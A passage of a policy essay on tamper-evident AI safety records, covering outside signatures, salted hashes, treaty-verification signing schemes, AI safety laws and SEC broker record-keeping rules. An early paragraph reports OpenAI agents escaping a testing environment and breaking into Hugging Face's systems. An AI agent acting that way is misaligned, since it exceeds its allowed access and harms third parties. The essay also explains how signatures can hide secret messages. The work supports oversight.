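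The kind of access an auditor has matters as well as the amount. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits by training neural networks to act as the auditor. In one task, which resembles the fraud a countersigner should worry about, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Seeing the model's internal calculations, especially in its early layers, helped most. In estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and more computing power helped more than access did. The models in both tasks were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to the largest AI models.

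Goyal and colleagues also describe how little access outsiders had after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. Without a list of those limits, a reader might take even an honest countersignature from such an investigation as a verdict on the whole incident.

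An auditor's income can also threaten its independence. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the findings, but that an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on pleasing the company. Other professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence, and a firm that specialises in auditing the few companies at the frontier could easily exceed that. Brundage and colleagues therefore want ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves results, which is a reason for a countersignature to name a person as well as the firm.

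Even a sound audit opinion can go out of date within days, because the developer may change the model, its filters or its access to outside tools. Brundage and colleagues want certifications to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. A signature in a log can't lapse this way, because nobody should be able to remove it, so the auditor should sign a later entry that withdraws or narrows the first. Readers have to check for such an entry.

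### Seismometers on the other side's territory

Brundage and colleagues model AAL-4 on the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side assumes the other might cheat. The oldest worked example of signed evidence between such parties comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Simmons writes in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that in the early 1970s Sandia had to find a way for the United States to trust data from seismic stations that would check Soviet compliance with a proposed nuclear test ban.

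The Soviet Union, as the *host*, had to be able to read everything a station sent, so that the Americans couldn't use it to send other information. The United States, as the *monitor*, had to be sure that the host couldn't alter the readings or invent quiet ones. Encrypting the data would have kept the host from reading it, and sending it unprotected would have let the host change it.

Public-key signatures were not yet available, so Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise in 1972:

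1. The station sent its readings unencrypted, so the host could read them at once.
2. It added a short *authenticator*, which depended on every block of the readings and on a secret key that only the monitor knew.
3. The monitor checked the authenticator. To forge one, the host would have had to break the encryption.
4. The monitor later gave the host the key. The host recomputed the authenticator to confirm that it contained no hidden message.
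5. The station moved on to a new key, because the host could now forge messages with the old one.

The host had to trust the monitor between steps 1 and 4. Shorter blocks of data, each with its own key, could reduce this period to little more than the round-trip time of a satellite signal.

With public-key cryptography, the host no longer had to wait and could check each message before it left the country. The station could sign its readings with a key that only the monitor knew and that the device would destroy if anyone tampered with the device. But this didn't settle disputes. If the monitor accused the host of a secret test, the host could reply that the monitor had forged the evidence with its own key, and the monitor couldn't prove otherwise. Simmons notes that this would matter a great deal if the monitor had to convince the United Nations, but not if it only wanted to decide whether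 to leave the treaty.

Sandia's answer was to chain together at least three signing devices, one each for the host, the monitor and an *arbiter*, the third party who would judge a dispute. Each party built its own device, kept its own signing key and gave the others the key for checking its signatures. The designers had considered a single key made from everyone's contributions, but the parties would have had to trust shared equipment. With separate devices, each needed to trust only its own. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* concludes that under this scheme nobody could forge data undetectably unless all the parties colluded. The host also couldn't disown an incriminating message by publishing its own key, because the message would still have the other signatures.

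*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that a signature can contain a secret message even when the host can read all the data. Many signature methods allow more than one valid signature for the same file, because the signer mixes in a random number. A dishonest signer can replace the random number with a message, which a partner who knows the signing key can recover. To everyone else, the signature looks normal. Ed25519, the method behind most witness cosignatures, could hide about 31 bytes in each signature this way. If an auditor installed a signing device on a developer's network, hourly signatures could carry out about 750 bytes a day, enough for passwords, although a device that receives only hashes has much less to steal.

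In the late 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories built and fielded an unattended seismic station for monitoring inside another country in less than 18 months. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (Draelos) describes a later module that signed treaty data using the US government's signature standard. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key authentication at every critical station in a network shared by many countries. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* reports a test in which a station that detects radioactive particles signed its messages and a data centre verified them.

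For a safety log, the developer is the host, the auditor or regulator is the monitor, and a court is the arbiter. If the developer and the regulator each sign with a separate key, neither can produce a fully signed record alone, and a court can check both signatures.

The comparison fails at the start of the record, because a seismometer signs its reading before the host can touch it, whereas an engineer can type the March result into the log. *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) proposes test software that runs in protected hardware and signs its own transcript, which would be a closer equivalent. Even in the treaty work, the designers assumed that the sensors were sound and that cheating could happen only by manipulating the data.

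### Governments as countersigners

The strongest reasons for having a public regulator countersign are that it can demand the records behind a claim, can punish a company for lying about them, and isn't funded by the developer's fees. A government is also likely to exist in 30 years, when an auditing firm may have closed. Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably necessary at AAL-4 to give the audit legitimacy, enforce it and handle national security information.

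Governments can change course quickly, though. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) named the US AI Safety Institute as a key recipient of developers' safety reports and described a presidential order that required companies to report test results. The next president revoked the order in January 2025, and the institute got a new name and remit that year. Supporters of countersignature by regulators can reply that existing signatures can still be verified after the agency is gone, as long as somebody independent has kept its public key and a record of when the key was valid.

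Opponents worry that any government signature will look like an endorsement. US securities law deals with the same problem. A company must register most public share offerings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it is illegal to tell buyers that registration means the agency has approved the shares. A similar rule could stop a developer from advertising an institute's receipt as a safety certificate. It would do less to stop newspapers from presenting the receipt as an endorsement, so an institute might prefer to issue receipts only to the log and not in a form that suits a press release.

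Leaks are a more serious objection, because a test record may explain how to make a weapon. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals could intercept such reports or that recipients might misuse them. Freedom-of-information laws could also require an agency to disclose what it holds, although they usually exempt trade secrets. Depositing only salted hashes answers both concerns, and a journalist who obtained a hash would hold another copy of it that the developer couldn't change.

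An agency that holds only hashes can sign only to confirm that it received them or, if it also checks the proofs, that the log is consistent. An official has to see the evidence to confirm that the March result is accurate. She could read it at the developer's offices and leave with only its hash and her conclusions, but her notes might still be subject to public-records requests. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers send the most dangerous details only to selected agencies.

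Officials can come under political pressure to sign, to refuse or to delay a request until after a launch. Issuing receipts automatically leaves them little room to do so. If the agency also keeps its receipts in a log that outside witnesses cosign, it can't quietly add a backdated receipt later. Judgements of accuracy or approval have no such safeguard, because they depend on people whom a minister may be able to dismiss.

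Governments may also lack the staff. Kolt and colleagues say a public recipient needs information security, technical competence, independence, and the power and resources to respond. They add that governments will have to develop this combination. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. They propose private auditors under a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB, the US regulator of audit firms, with the government giving final approval to its standards. A public body could then sign receipts itself and leave the testing to accredited auditors, though the auditors might still depend on developers' fees.

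Kolt and colleagues raise a different risk, that developers who must disclose test results may run less rigorous tests. They suggest *safe harbours*, rules that protect a company from liability for what it reports. A safe harbour for an honest "over" result might encourage developers to log it, but shouldn't protect a developer that alters the result afterwards.

The hardest objection is that a government may have its own reasons to overlook a rewritten record or forge a date. It may use the model in its armed forces, want its national companies to beat foreign ones, or need somebody to blame after an accident. Sandia's solution suggests asking several states to sign, each with its own equipment and key. If three states issue receipts and readers require two, a false date needs the help of two governments, and no single government can block the log by refusing to sign.

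Allied governments might still act together, so the group should include states with competing interests. That is much easier to arrange for receipts than for judgements of accuracy, because export controls may bar a developer from showing its most sensitive records to foreign officials. A foreign state could safely sign for the hash of the March result, but it would probably have to rely on someone else to judge whether the result was true.

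## What AI laws and commitments place in outside hands

The main AI safety laws require summaries on the developer's website, short incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, an auditor's report with the confidential parts removed. Outside the European Union, the full versions almost always stay with the developer. None of these laws requires a developer to send anyone a hash of its safety records.

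### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois has the most detailed rules. Its SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538, is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. A large developer then has to let out four kinds of record:

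| Record | When | What outsiders get | Who must keep the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | By the day of release | Public summaries of risk assessments and their results | The developer, for 5 years, if it redacted anything |
| Risks from internal use of models | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | A summary, sent to the state's emergency management agency | No rule |
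| Incident report | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | The date, the reasons it qualifies and a short statement, sent to the agency and the attorney general | No rule |
| Audit report | Within 30 days after the developer receives it | A public summary, and a redacted copy for the public, the agency and the attorney general | The developer, for as long as a model is in use plus 5 years |

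Suppose the March test and the April release happen in 2028. The developer keeps the test result itself but has to publish a machine-readable summary of it by release day. If the summary reports "over", anyone who saved a copy can contradict a denial in June. But outsiders have no record of the result before the release, so the developer can change it in the weeks after the test and publish a summary that matches.

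The cyberattack in June may not lead to a report. Illinois counts harm from a model as a critical safety incident mainly when it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Even then, helping somebody make a weapon counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which somebody used the model as a tool to break into a hospital's network would probably fall outside the definition. If the attack does qualify, the date the agency receives the report shows that the company knew about the attack by then, but not what it knew in March.

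The annual audit comes closest to the March record, because the auditor is entitled to all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published. She must have no financial interest in the developer, and her pay can't depend on her findings. Her report covers whether the developer substantially complied with the law, any material departures from it, the company's internal controls and the kinds of information she reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

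If she arrives in December, however, the developer has had nine months to rewrite the log, and she sees only the current version. The Act does not govern how a developer keeps or signs its underlying test logs. It does not require hashes, timestamps, outside copies or the signature of the engineer who ran a test. The lead auditor's signature is the only one it requires on a safety document.

The Act's penalties also don't cover failing to keep the unredacted audit report for the required period, although destroying it might break other laws. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only for failures the Act lists. These include missing an audit, failing to report an incident, making a materially misleading statement and not following the company's own safety framework.

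The duty to follow a framework could make up for some of this. From 2028, a large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the framework commits the company to sending an outside witness a checkpoint every hour, skipping the checkpoints becomes a punishable violation that the auditor has to look for. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its log could therefore bind itself without waiting for a new law. However, the developer can also amend the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

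### What the auditor can take away

The Act lets a developer require the auditor to work on its premises and bar her from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing material. There are good reasons for these limits, since a leaked transcript could help criminals or rivals. But if a court wants to know in 2031 what the auditor saw in 2028, it will have only her report and whatever files the developer then hands over, and she will have no notes or copies to check those files against.

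The state isn't much better placed. It can ask only for a copy of the audit report with the developer's redactions, and the Act gives it no right to an unredacted one. The drafters evidently expected the state to obtain unredacted reports now and then, perhaps during an investigation, because the Act exempts those "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from freedom-of-information requests.

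A salted hash would fill much of this gap. While on the premises, the auditor could hash each record she examines, along with the log's latest checkpoint, and list the hashes where her report describes what she reviewed. The developer may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it would struggle to justify removing 32 random-looking bytes on any of those grounds. The list would then reach the public and two state bodies. A year later, a different auditor could ask for the same records and check them against the hashes to see whether they had changed.

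For this to work, the developer has to keep the salts, and the auditor has to compute the hashes herself or on a machine she trusts. A developer might also argue that writing down a hash counts as copying. One sentence in the law giving auditors the right to keep hashes of what they review would settle that.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of these state laws, and Illinois's reporting rules closely resemble it. A large developer must publish a framework and, at release, a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless it has set another reasonable schedule, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must retain redacted material for five years. The law does not require an audit, so no outsider has to sign any of these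 records.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the time for incident reports to 72 hours but does not require an audit either. The version that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, had stronger record-keeping rules than any current state law. It would have required developers to keep records of their tests and results, detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the procedure, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The state then rewrote the Act along the lines of California's law, which has no such rule.

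Even the 2025 version would have left those details with the developer. A duty to keep test records protects them from careless deletion and makes deliberate deletion riskier, but a company could still alter a record and present the altered version. If the developer had also sent the state a hash of each test file when it made the file, the records kept for five years on its own servers would be much stronger evidence.

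### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates logs of how AI systems operate, rather than developers' safety logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically while running. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs that it controls for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet, and neither article requires anyone to hash or sign the logs or deposit a copy with an outside party. A hiring tool's log may show what the tool did to an applicant on a given day, but it won't show whether the developer's tests had found a problem before the sale. Article 18 is more relevant to that question because it requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years.

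Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. Developers of these models must test them, document the tests and report serious incidents. If the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, asks for their technical documentation, they must show it.

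The Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show compliance, goes further. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a *Model Report* by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. A developer acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report. The AI Office receives the full text, except where national security law requires redactions. The report explains the risk assessments and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer keeps its own documentation for at least ten years after release.

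Of the rules now in force, this one would do most to stop the June rewrite. The AI Office would have had the developer's own account of the March result since April, and a regulator can compare two texts without cryptography. But the protection starts only at release and covers only what the developer wrote in the report, not the underlying log. Not every developer accepts it; Meta, for example, declined to sign the Code in 2025.

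Hashes would help the AI Office check the sample transcripts. At present the developer chooses them, and the AI Office has to trust that the choice was random. If a test produces 2,000 transcripts, the developer could put their salted hashes in a Merkle tree and include the root in the Model Report. The AI Office would then pick its own numbers, say 12, 407 and 1,655, and ask for those transcripts with their inclusion proofs, which take 11 hashes each. The developer couldn't write new transcripts to order, because they wouldn't match the root. It could still have invented all 2,000 before sending the report, though that would be a more serious deception than choosing five flattering ones.

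### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would cover the same ground at the federal level. One of its two outside checks is an annual audit, on terms almost identical to those in Illinois, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers could stop the auditor from copying anything, and they would keep the full report while a model was in use and for five years afterward.

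Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private firm licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The firm would judge whether the developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough, and issue a report signed by its lead partner at least every six months.

Three details would leave the developer with less control than it has under Illinois's Act:

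- The verification firm sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment. In Illinois the developer gets the auditor's report first and has 30 days to redact it.
- The firm's report has to describe any material limit on what it was allowed to see, and the developer's security rules for the firm must be "narrowly tailored".
- When a developer redacts a publication, it sends the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This seems to include the audit report, though another passage of the bill tells the developer to send the government a redacted one.

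The fines, up to $1 million a day, would apply to any violation of the reporting section, including a failure to keep the audit report. But neither the audit rules nor the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office covers how developers keep their test logs. The Under Secretary could address this gap without Congress, because the bill allows regulations on the format of everything developers submit. A regulation could require every submission to include the log's current checkpoint.

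Passing the bill would also weaken outside record-keeping. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, and the clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Three state governments that hold separate copies of an incident report are harder to influence than one department in Washington. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports, which would restore some of that protection.

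The federal recipient's independence is in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department known as CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wanted to protect a national champion could discard a damaging file, but it couldn't easily get rid of a hash that several other parties also held.

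The bill's prospects were poor at last report. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI supports it. Two weeks later, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

### The White House accord

In September 2026, the White House and six companies agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" instead of a law. Duball lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI. The commitment's four points cover internal controls, people with enough authority to run them, outside assessment, and a board-level committee that reviews internal progress reports. It had no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally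 binding".

The companies accepted dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| The end of 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| The end of January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

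The board date is the least firm. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by then. Stan adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

None of the five commitments requires a safety record to go to anyone outside the company and its auditor. The progress reports go to the company's directors, and the commitments don't specify whether the auditor signs anything, who receives the findings or how long anyone must keep them. An auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from competitors who don't. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the danger is real, because a company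 with a 31 December deadline and no standard to meet can hire the least demanding firm.

The federal government may also receive records. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* describes a voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days to review a frontier model before its release. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House has no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies will know the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell which records the reviewers receive or whether they keep copies. If the government kept hashes of the records, or let a witness do so, a court could later establish which version of the March result the reviewers had seen, without the framework becoming public.

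### Who decides what the public reads

Hiring auditors has led to a dispute over who controls their reports. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators were discussing whether staff should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once.

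The companies dispute parts of this, and Stan (2026) summarises their replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when the cuts were large. In the talks, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but three days later Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have shifted.

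Both sides have a point, because the same paragraph can be a trade secret and the best evidence that a model is dangerous. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Cryptography can't decide which paragraphs to publish, but it can stop redaction from turning into rewriting:

1. The auditor splits her report into passages, joins each to its own salt and hashes it.
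2. She builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and signs the root.
3. The developer redacts a passage by replacing it, and its salt, with its hash.
4. A reader hashes the visible passages with their salts, puts the supplied hashes in the gaps and compares the result with the signed root.

The reader then knows that every visible word is the auditor's and how many passages are missing. If a court later orders the developer to reveal a missing passage, anyone can check that it is the original. Each passage needs its own salt, because some will be short enough to guess. The scheme allows a developer to black out half the report, but not to hide that it has done so.

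A developer with the right to sign off reports can get round this by asking for changes before the auditor signs the root. The auditor can protect herself by having a timestamping authority (TSA) stamp the root of her draft before she sends it for review. If the final report differs, a court that obtains the draft can see what changed. Some changes will be honest corrections of fact, so a difference justifies questions but doesn't prove pressure. Her contract also has to let her keep the draft, and a developer that is allowed to forbid copying can refuse this.

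### Signatures, receipts and checkpoints

An outside signature can mean "received", "consistent with what we saw before", "checked and accurate" or "approved". The regimes create few of these:

| Regime | Outside signature | What a deposited hash would add |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | "Checked", by the lead auditor, but for compliance with the Act and not for each test result | Proof of which records the auditor saw |
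| California, New York | None | A date for test records that now stay inside the company |
| EU Code of Practice | None required, though the AI Office holds the full report | A fixed set of transcripts from which the AI Office can sample |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | "Checked", by the auditor, and a verification firm's signed opinion on whether safeguards are adequate | A link from each report to the log underneath |
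| White House accord | Not specified | Any outside trace at all |

The verification firm's opinion is the closest of these to an approval, but the developer doesn't need a favourable one to release a model. The Secretary of Commerce could separately suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. State agencies can note when a report arrives, but the Illinois Act doesn't require them to return a signed receipt, so a developer and an agency could later disagree about what was submitted.

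None of the regimes creates the "consistent" signature, although it would be the easiest to add to existing filings. A developer could attach its latest checkpoint, with a consistency proof from the previous one, to each quarterly summary. The agency's computer would check the proof and return a signed receipt, and no official would have to read a test record or keep it secret. Three months or so is a long anchoring interval, but the next filing would fix the March result.

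Requiring a log checkpoint in each incident report would shorten the time a developer has to rewrite entries not covered by its last filing. After learning of a qualifying incident, it would have at most 72 hours in Illinois and 15 days in California.

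## Broker-dealer records: third-party custody under SEC Rule 17a-4

A checkpoint attached to an incident report would let a state agency prove that a developer had changed its March result. If the developer deleted the record or refused to hand it over, the agency could read it only from a copy kept by someone outside the company.

An outsider who keeps a copy has *custody of the record*, which gives them powers that a key or a hash doesn't:

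| What the outsider holds | If the developer alters the March record | If the developer deletes or withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key | The outsider can refuse to sign the altered log | No help |
| A salted hash | The outsider can show that the record has changed | The outsider can show that a record is missing |
| An encrypted copy, but not the key to it | The original survives, but only someone with the key can read it | The same |
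| A readable copy | The outsider can show the original | The outsider can supply the record |

A custodian's readable copy still needs a hash to verify it. If the custodian's file reads "over" and the developer's reads "not over", the developer can say that the custodian altered its file. The version whose hash matches the log entry under a cosigned checkpoint is the original.

Since 1977, US securities law has required outside record-holders to give regulators access to stockbrokers' records. The rules have changed several times, mostly because brokers complained about the cost and the risk of leaks. An AI developer would probably make the same complaints.

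### What a broker has to keep

A *broker-dealer* is a firm that trades shares, bonds and other securities for its customers or for itself. Rule 17a-3 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, lists the records the firm must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long it must keep them:

| Record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|
| Blotter, an itemised daily record of trades, deliveries of securities and cash | 6 years |
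| Communications about the firm's business | 3 years |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm |

A broker-dealer must keep blotters and communications easily accessible for the first two years. Investment advisers, under a different rule, keep their communications for five years. SIFMA, the main trade association for US securities firms, asks for a uniform three-year period in its letter to the SEC, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), and says three years has given regulators ample time.

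A three-year retention period would be too short for the AI developer in the earlier example. If a regulator opened the log three years after the June cyberattack, the company would have been free to delete its messages from March for the past three months.

### Storage that nobody can overwrite

In 1997 the SEC let broker-dealers keep electronic records, but only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as *WORM* ("write once, read many"). The SEC (2022) says in the release adopting the current rules that it had optical disks such as CD-ROMs in mind. Firms had to give each disk a serial number, mark it with the retention period and store a duplicate separately. In 2003 the SEC also accepted hardware and software that together block changes until the retention period ends, and in 2019 it accepted software alone.

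A software lock doesn't stop the people who administer it, so a broker whose own staff run the lock can remove records. If an outside storage company runs the lock and won't lift it early even for the customer, the broker needs that company's help to remove a record. Optical disks also let a firm replace its records without outside help, since it could burn a new disk and destroy the old one. The rule required a separate duplicate, but the firm could hold the duplicate itself.

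Brokers disliked write-once, read-many (WORM) storage because they used the archive only to satisfy the rule. They ran their business on live systems that changed with every trade, then copied the records into the archive. LPL Financial, a large brokerage, told the SEC that the archive was expensive to build and maintain. Fidelity said that examiners usually asked for extracts from the live systems anyway, because WORM records are hard to search.

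The SEC agreed with brokers that its staff seldom asked for the archived copy, but said they would request it if they suspected that someone had altered a record. A manager who edits the live record knows that an examiner can compare it with the archive, so the archive may deter tampering even if examiners rarely open it.

### The audit-trail alternative

In October 2022 the SEC gave brokers a choice between WORM and an *audit trail*, with a deadline of 3 May 2023 for complying with the amended rule. Under the audit-trail option, a firm can keep its records on its ordinary business system if the system can recreate the original of any record that somebody changes or deletes. SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, lists what the trail must contain:

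- every change to the record and every deletion, in whole or in part
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it
- the identity of the individual who did this, if applicable
- any other information needed to keep the record authentic and recreate the original.

Suppose an AI developer used such a system, and in June an engineer changed the March result from "over" to "not over". The audit trail would keep the original result, the time of the edit and the engineer's user ID. A regulator who asked only for the record would get "not over", because the SEC requires a firm to produce the audit trail only on request.

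A database administrator might be able to change the record and the audit trail together. This would break the rule, but the rule doesn't require a hash, an outside timestamp or an outside copy that would expose the change. The SEC designed the audit trail to give the same protection as WORM storage, and it probably does against an ordinary employee, but not against a whole firm that previously relied on an outside company's lock.

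Several commenters wanted a looser standard, like the one the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, switched to in 2017. That standard requires "appropriate systems and controls" that keep records authentic and reliable. The SEC rejected this approach because it wanted a result it could test. An examiner can ask a firm to produce the original of a modified record and see whether it does, but people can disagree at length about whether a control is appropriate. The same reasoning applies to AI laws that require developers to keep adequate records of their tests.

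One smaller change to the SEC's proposal would matter more to an AI developer than to a broker. The proposal would have required firms to be able to recreate interim versions of a record as well as the original. Commenters asked when the audit trail had to begin, and the SEC dropped the requirement for interim versions, explaining that the trail covers only the final records that its rules require. A broker's blotter may change all day, but only the finished daily record needs a trail. If an AI law similarly treated the signed evaluation report as the final record, staff could change "over" to "not over" in a draft without leaving any trace. To prevent this, the law would have to name the raw output of each test as a record in its own right.

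The SEC also changed the requirement to identify the person making an edit after a commenter pointed out that automated processes often make edits. The audit trail must still record when a process made an edit, but it only has to identify editors who are individuals. A developer whose AI agents run tests and write up the results would also need to log which agent made each change and who was responsible for it.

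### From an outside party to an executive

Examiners need access to a broker's records even if the broker refuses to provide them. Before the 2022 changes, a broker that kept any of its records only in electronic form had to engage an outside party that could access and download them. This *designated third party* promised to give regulators the information they needed to download the records, and to download the records itself if the broker failed to. It filed these promises with the broker's examining authority, which for most brokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees.

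The designated third party protected against a broker refusing to produce records more than against records being lost or altered. The rule didn't require it to keep copies or to compare current records with earlier ones. It also promised to download a record only if it was given the storage medium, so the promise didn't cover disks that a broker had destroyed.

In 2021 the SEC proposed replacing the third party with a senior officer of the broker. Firms had complained that the requirement was out of date and that giving an outsider access to client information "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". NCC Group, a security company, objected that the third party gave regulators an independent way to reach the records, which gave brokers a reason to cooperate from the start. The company 17a-4, LLC, which provides the service and so had business to lose, also objected.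 It said the main benefit of the service was its regular meetings with clients, which brought their compliance and technology staff together to discuss how the firm kept its records.

As a compromise, the SEC lets each firm either keep a designated third party or name a *designated executive officer*, a member of senior management who makes the same promises. The officer can appoint up to two deputies, who must report to the officer directly or indirectly, and up to three technical specialists. SIFMA had complained that nobody senior in a large firm could be expected to know every password. The SEC replied that the officer could rely on the specialists and on the firm's list of where it stores its records, but would remain responsible.

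The change removed the one outsider whose refusal to go along could have stopped a broker from withholding its records:

| What the broker wants to do | Outsiders it needed under the old rule | Outsiders it needs with an executive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold an electronic record on its own servers | One, the designated third party, unless the broker cut off its access | None |
| Alter an electronic record on its own servers | None | None |
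| Withhold a paper record in an outside warehouse | One, the warehouse company | One, the warehouse company |

An executive officer who breaks a signed promise to a regulator may face personal consequences, which is some deterrent. But the chief executive can dismiss the officer, and the deputies and specialists all work for the same firm. The SEC's own example of when regulators might need help is a broker that has failed financially and no longer has enough staff to answer requests. The arrangement looks weakest there, because the officer may have left too.

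The SEC also removed an option that let brokers meet part of the old rule by placing a copy of their file formats and source code in *escrow*, meaning with a neutral party who would release it when needed. This change drew no comments. A broker now has to keep the information needed to find and open its records, and provide it on request.

### Promises from whoever holds the records

Another part of Rule 17a-4 applies to anyone outside the firm who prepares or stores its records, on paper or electronically. The SEC adopted it in 1977, after finding that records weren't always available when brokers or their service companies had financial trouble. Some bookkeeping companies might refuse to release a broker's records until the broker paid its bill.

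A third party that holds a broker's records must file a written promise with the SEC. In it, the third party acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and agrees to let the SEC's representatives examine them and to supply complete, current copies promptly. The broker remains responsible for its records.

Cloud storage made this promise difficult to keep. A warehouse company can copy the files it stores, but a cloud provider often stores data that its customer has encrypted and that the provider can't read. Several commenters told the SEC that providers were unable or unwilling to sign. The SEC accepted that cloud storage was different but pointed out that the provider could still block the broker's access to its own records.

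Since the 2022 changes, a cloud provider has been able to sign a weaker promise, in which it agrees to help regulators reach the records "within its ability" and not to stand in their way. This option is available only if the broker can reach the records without the provider doing anything, which rules out arrangements where the broker has to ask the provider for copies or decryption. The full promise gives the regulator a second source for the record, while under the weaker one the regulator must still get it through the broker.

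FINRA warned that some brokers were signing contracts that let storage companies delete their records, usually over unpaid fees. The SEC then confirmed that such contracts conflict with Rule 17a-4. A broker whose records are deleted this way has broken the law, and the storage company may be liable for helping.

The industry wants to abolish the promise that record-holders must sign. SIFMA told the SEC in October 2025 that some cloud providers still refuse to sign it. SIFMA also said that the SEC has "rarely—if ever" used the provision to get a broker's documents from a provider, and that the SEC can already force brokers and their senior managers to produce them. SIFMA was wrong to say that the SEC imposes nothing similar on any other type of regulated firm, because dealers in security-based swaps come under a parallel rule.

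The provision can be useful even if it is rarely used, because a broker has less reason to refuse a request when the regulator can go to the warehouse instead. SIFMA's argument is stronger for encrypted cloud storage, where the provider has nothing readable to hand over and its signature adds little beyond a promise not to obstruct.

### Messages that nobody recorded

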